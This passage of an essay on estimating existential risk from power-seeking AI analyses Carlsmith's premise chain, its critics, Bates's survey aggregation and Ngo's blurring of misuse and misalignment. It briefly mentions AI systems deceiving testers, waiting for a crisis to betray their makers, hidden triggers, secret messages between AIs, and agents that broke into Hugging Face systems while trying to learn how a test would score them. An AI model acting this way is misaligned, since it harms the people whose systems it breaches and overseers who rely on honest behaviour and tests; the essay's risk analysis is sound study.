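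| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
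| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third premise has a low probability partly because it requires a dangerous system to look good enough to use. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless the system deceived its testers, and he was unsure how common such deception would be. On the fifth premise, he thought the world would be in serious trouble after a trillion dollars of damage but might still recover.

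Stopping at Carlsmith's fourth premise gives a probability of 14% instead of 5%. Hadshar lists that 14% beside the tournament's forecasts of a catastrophe, but the 14% includes much smaller disasters, because the fourth premise requires only that damage exceed a trillion dollars. Carlsmith equates that to about six Hurricane Katrinas, and cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

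Small changes to each premise can have a large combined effect. When Carlsmith used low and high estimates for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives only the new total, but he could have reached it without changing any single probability dramatically. Raising each of the first five probabilities by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes 75%, doubles the result.

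### Whether long chains understate the risk

Carlsmith himself warned that splitting an argument into many steps can bias the answer downward, because people hesitate to call any step nearly certain and each extra step lowers the combined probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% will give the conclusion at most 53% if the argument has six steps, and at most 28% if it has twelve. People may also forget to assume, when estimating each step, that the earlier ones have happened. If AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, for example, controlling it has proved difficult, and this should raise the probability of the next step.

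As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The match is only weak reassurance, because he already knew the answer from the longer version.

Another objection is that a catastrophe could happen even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong commercial incentive. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, praised the report's reasoning but thought 5% was much too low. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* makes a related objection, that the report should consider whether people will reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than whether they will avoid one. People who contain a dangerous system in 2050 may face another in 2055. If ten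 such systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40%.

Carlsmith agreed that his figure was a lower bound, even for AI that seeks power, but he would have added only a percentage point or two for the missing routes. Replying to critics in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he argued that refusing to split up a claim is also risky, because it can hide how many things must be true at once. The chain can't settle this dispute because it gives the probability of only one route. Critics who think the total is much higher need to describe the other routes and estimate their probabilities. The 5% also excluded misuse, so it was an incomplete estimate of the total risk from AI.

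### What uncertainty does to the product

Bates accepted Carlsmith's structure but objected to using a single number for each premise. Bates surveyed 42 people from online forums concerned with AI risk, asking for probabilities for a version of Carlsmith's premises, then used a computer to generate 5,000 artificial forecasts by picking a survey answer at random for each premise. This sampling method came from a 2018 paper in which Sandberg, Drexler and Ord tried to explain why humans have seen no aliens.

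About half of the artificial forecasts put the risk below 3%, and about 5% put it at 50% or more. The results are lopsided because each forecast multiplies the probabilities of several steps, so one very low answer makes the overall risk low, however high the other answers are. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give a risk of 1.3%. Bates's headline figure was 1.6%, far below the 18.7% that came from multiplying typical answers.

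Two choices account for most of this fall. The first was to mix different people's answers. One reader of the essay imagined a forecaster who gives 10% to all six premises and another who gives 99%. Their overall risk estimates are one in a million and 94%, with an average of 47%. If a computer picks one of their answers at random for each premise, the average falls to 2.6%. Mixing makes sense if people's errors on each premise are unrelated, but not if some people are generally more pessimistic about AI than others.

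The second choice was how to average the results. Bates used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme forecasts more influence than an ordinary average does. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. Somebody betting on the outcome should treat it as 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Bates and the readers worked out what the survey gives under each choice:

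| | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The method of averaging makes the larger difference, and Bates conceded that there was no strong principled reason to prefer either method. The low headline figure is therefore poor evidence that AI is safer than people thought. Bates cared more about the spread, and argued that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is low or high instead of preparing for something in between. That advice doesn't depend on the average, but the spread shows how much 42 people disagreed, not how the real risk is distributed. Narayanan and Kapoor would have no reason to trust any of the four results, because they argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can justify such inputs.

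### Where misuse ends and misalignment begins

Estimating each pathway's risk separately also depends on telling the pathways apart. One simple model assigns each to a stage in an AI system's life. Misalignment arises in training, when the system acquires its goals, and misuse in deployment, when people gain access to it. Systemic risks, such as dependence on machines that nobody can oversee, arise as AI spreads through the economy, and competition makes all three kinds of risk worse.

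The model fits several recent cases. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, without any outside user, while the spies who used Claude in 2025 needed an AI system that was already available. The model fits less well when a company's own staff misuse an unreleased system. It also doesn't give the order in which disasters would happen. A system could acquire a dangerous goal in training and act on it only years later, as in Christiano's story of systems that wait for a crisis. Terrorists could misuse a weaker system in the meantime.

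Ngo (2024) proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk given in October. When AI is a tool, a person must carry out the harmful plan. Once AI systems are agents, a person can misuse one by telling it to carry out the plan on its own, and its behaviour may then look much the same as if the idea had been its own.

Ngo argued that the technical defences overlap too. Developers must monitor what their systems do in either case. A system waiting to betray its makers resembles one in which somebody has planted a hidden trigger, because a particular input would suddenly change how either behaves. Secret messages between AI systems resemble jailbreaks, except that an AI, not a person, writes the harmful input. He suggested a single category, the "misaligned coalition", for any group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately,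 whoever is in charge.

Ngo suggested that where a harmful plan comes from may not be the main thing to focus on when classifying risks. The victims of the two attacks would probably agree. In both, AI agents broke into computer systems and took data, and the defenders had to find the intruders and shut them out whether or not a human had sent them. But a developer needs to know where the plan came from to prevent the next attack. Anthropic could ban the spies' accounts. OpenAI had no account to ban, and had to change how it trained and confined its own models.

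His category also leaves out some dangers. A cult that wants to kill as many people as possible may not be seeking power, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how a test would score them. A gradual loss of control may not involve a coalition.

Merging the categories would simplify some forecasts, because nobody would need to ask whether misuse or takeover came first. The disagreement about timing would remain. In the invented example above, the chance of either by 2050 would be 71% with AGI in 2030 and 39% with AGI in 2045. Forecasters would also still have to consider the two causes separately to estimate the combined risk, because misuse depends on how many people want to do harm and takeover depends on what goals AI systems acquire.

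Ngo thought it more useful to divide the risks by the size of the actor. People who fear a terrorist with a biological weapon want to restrict access to powerful AI, but those who fear that a government will build the weapon may want wider access, since the government will have the AI anyway and everyone else will need it for defence. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) similarly separates dangers that call for more control from those that call for wider distribution, and warns that a remedy for one can make the other worse. By this test, a terrorist attack and a coup by the head of an AI company belong in different categories, although both are misuse.
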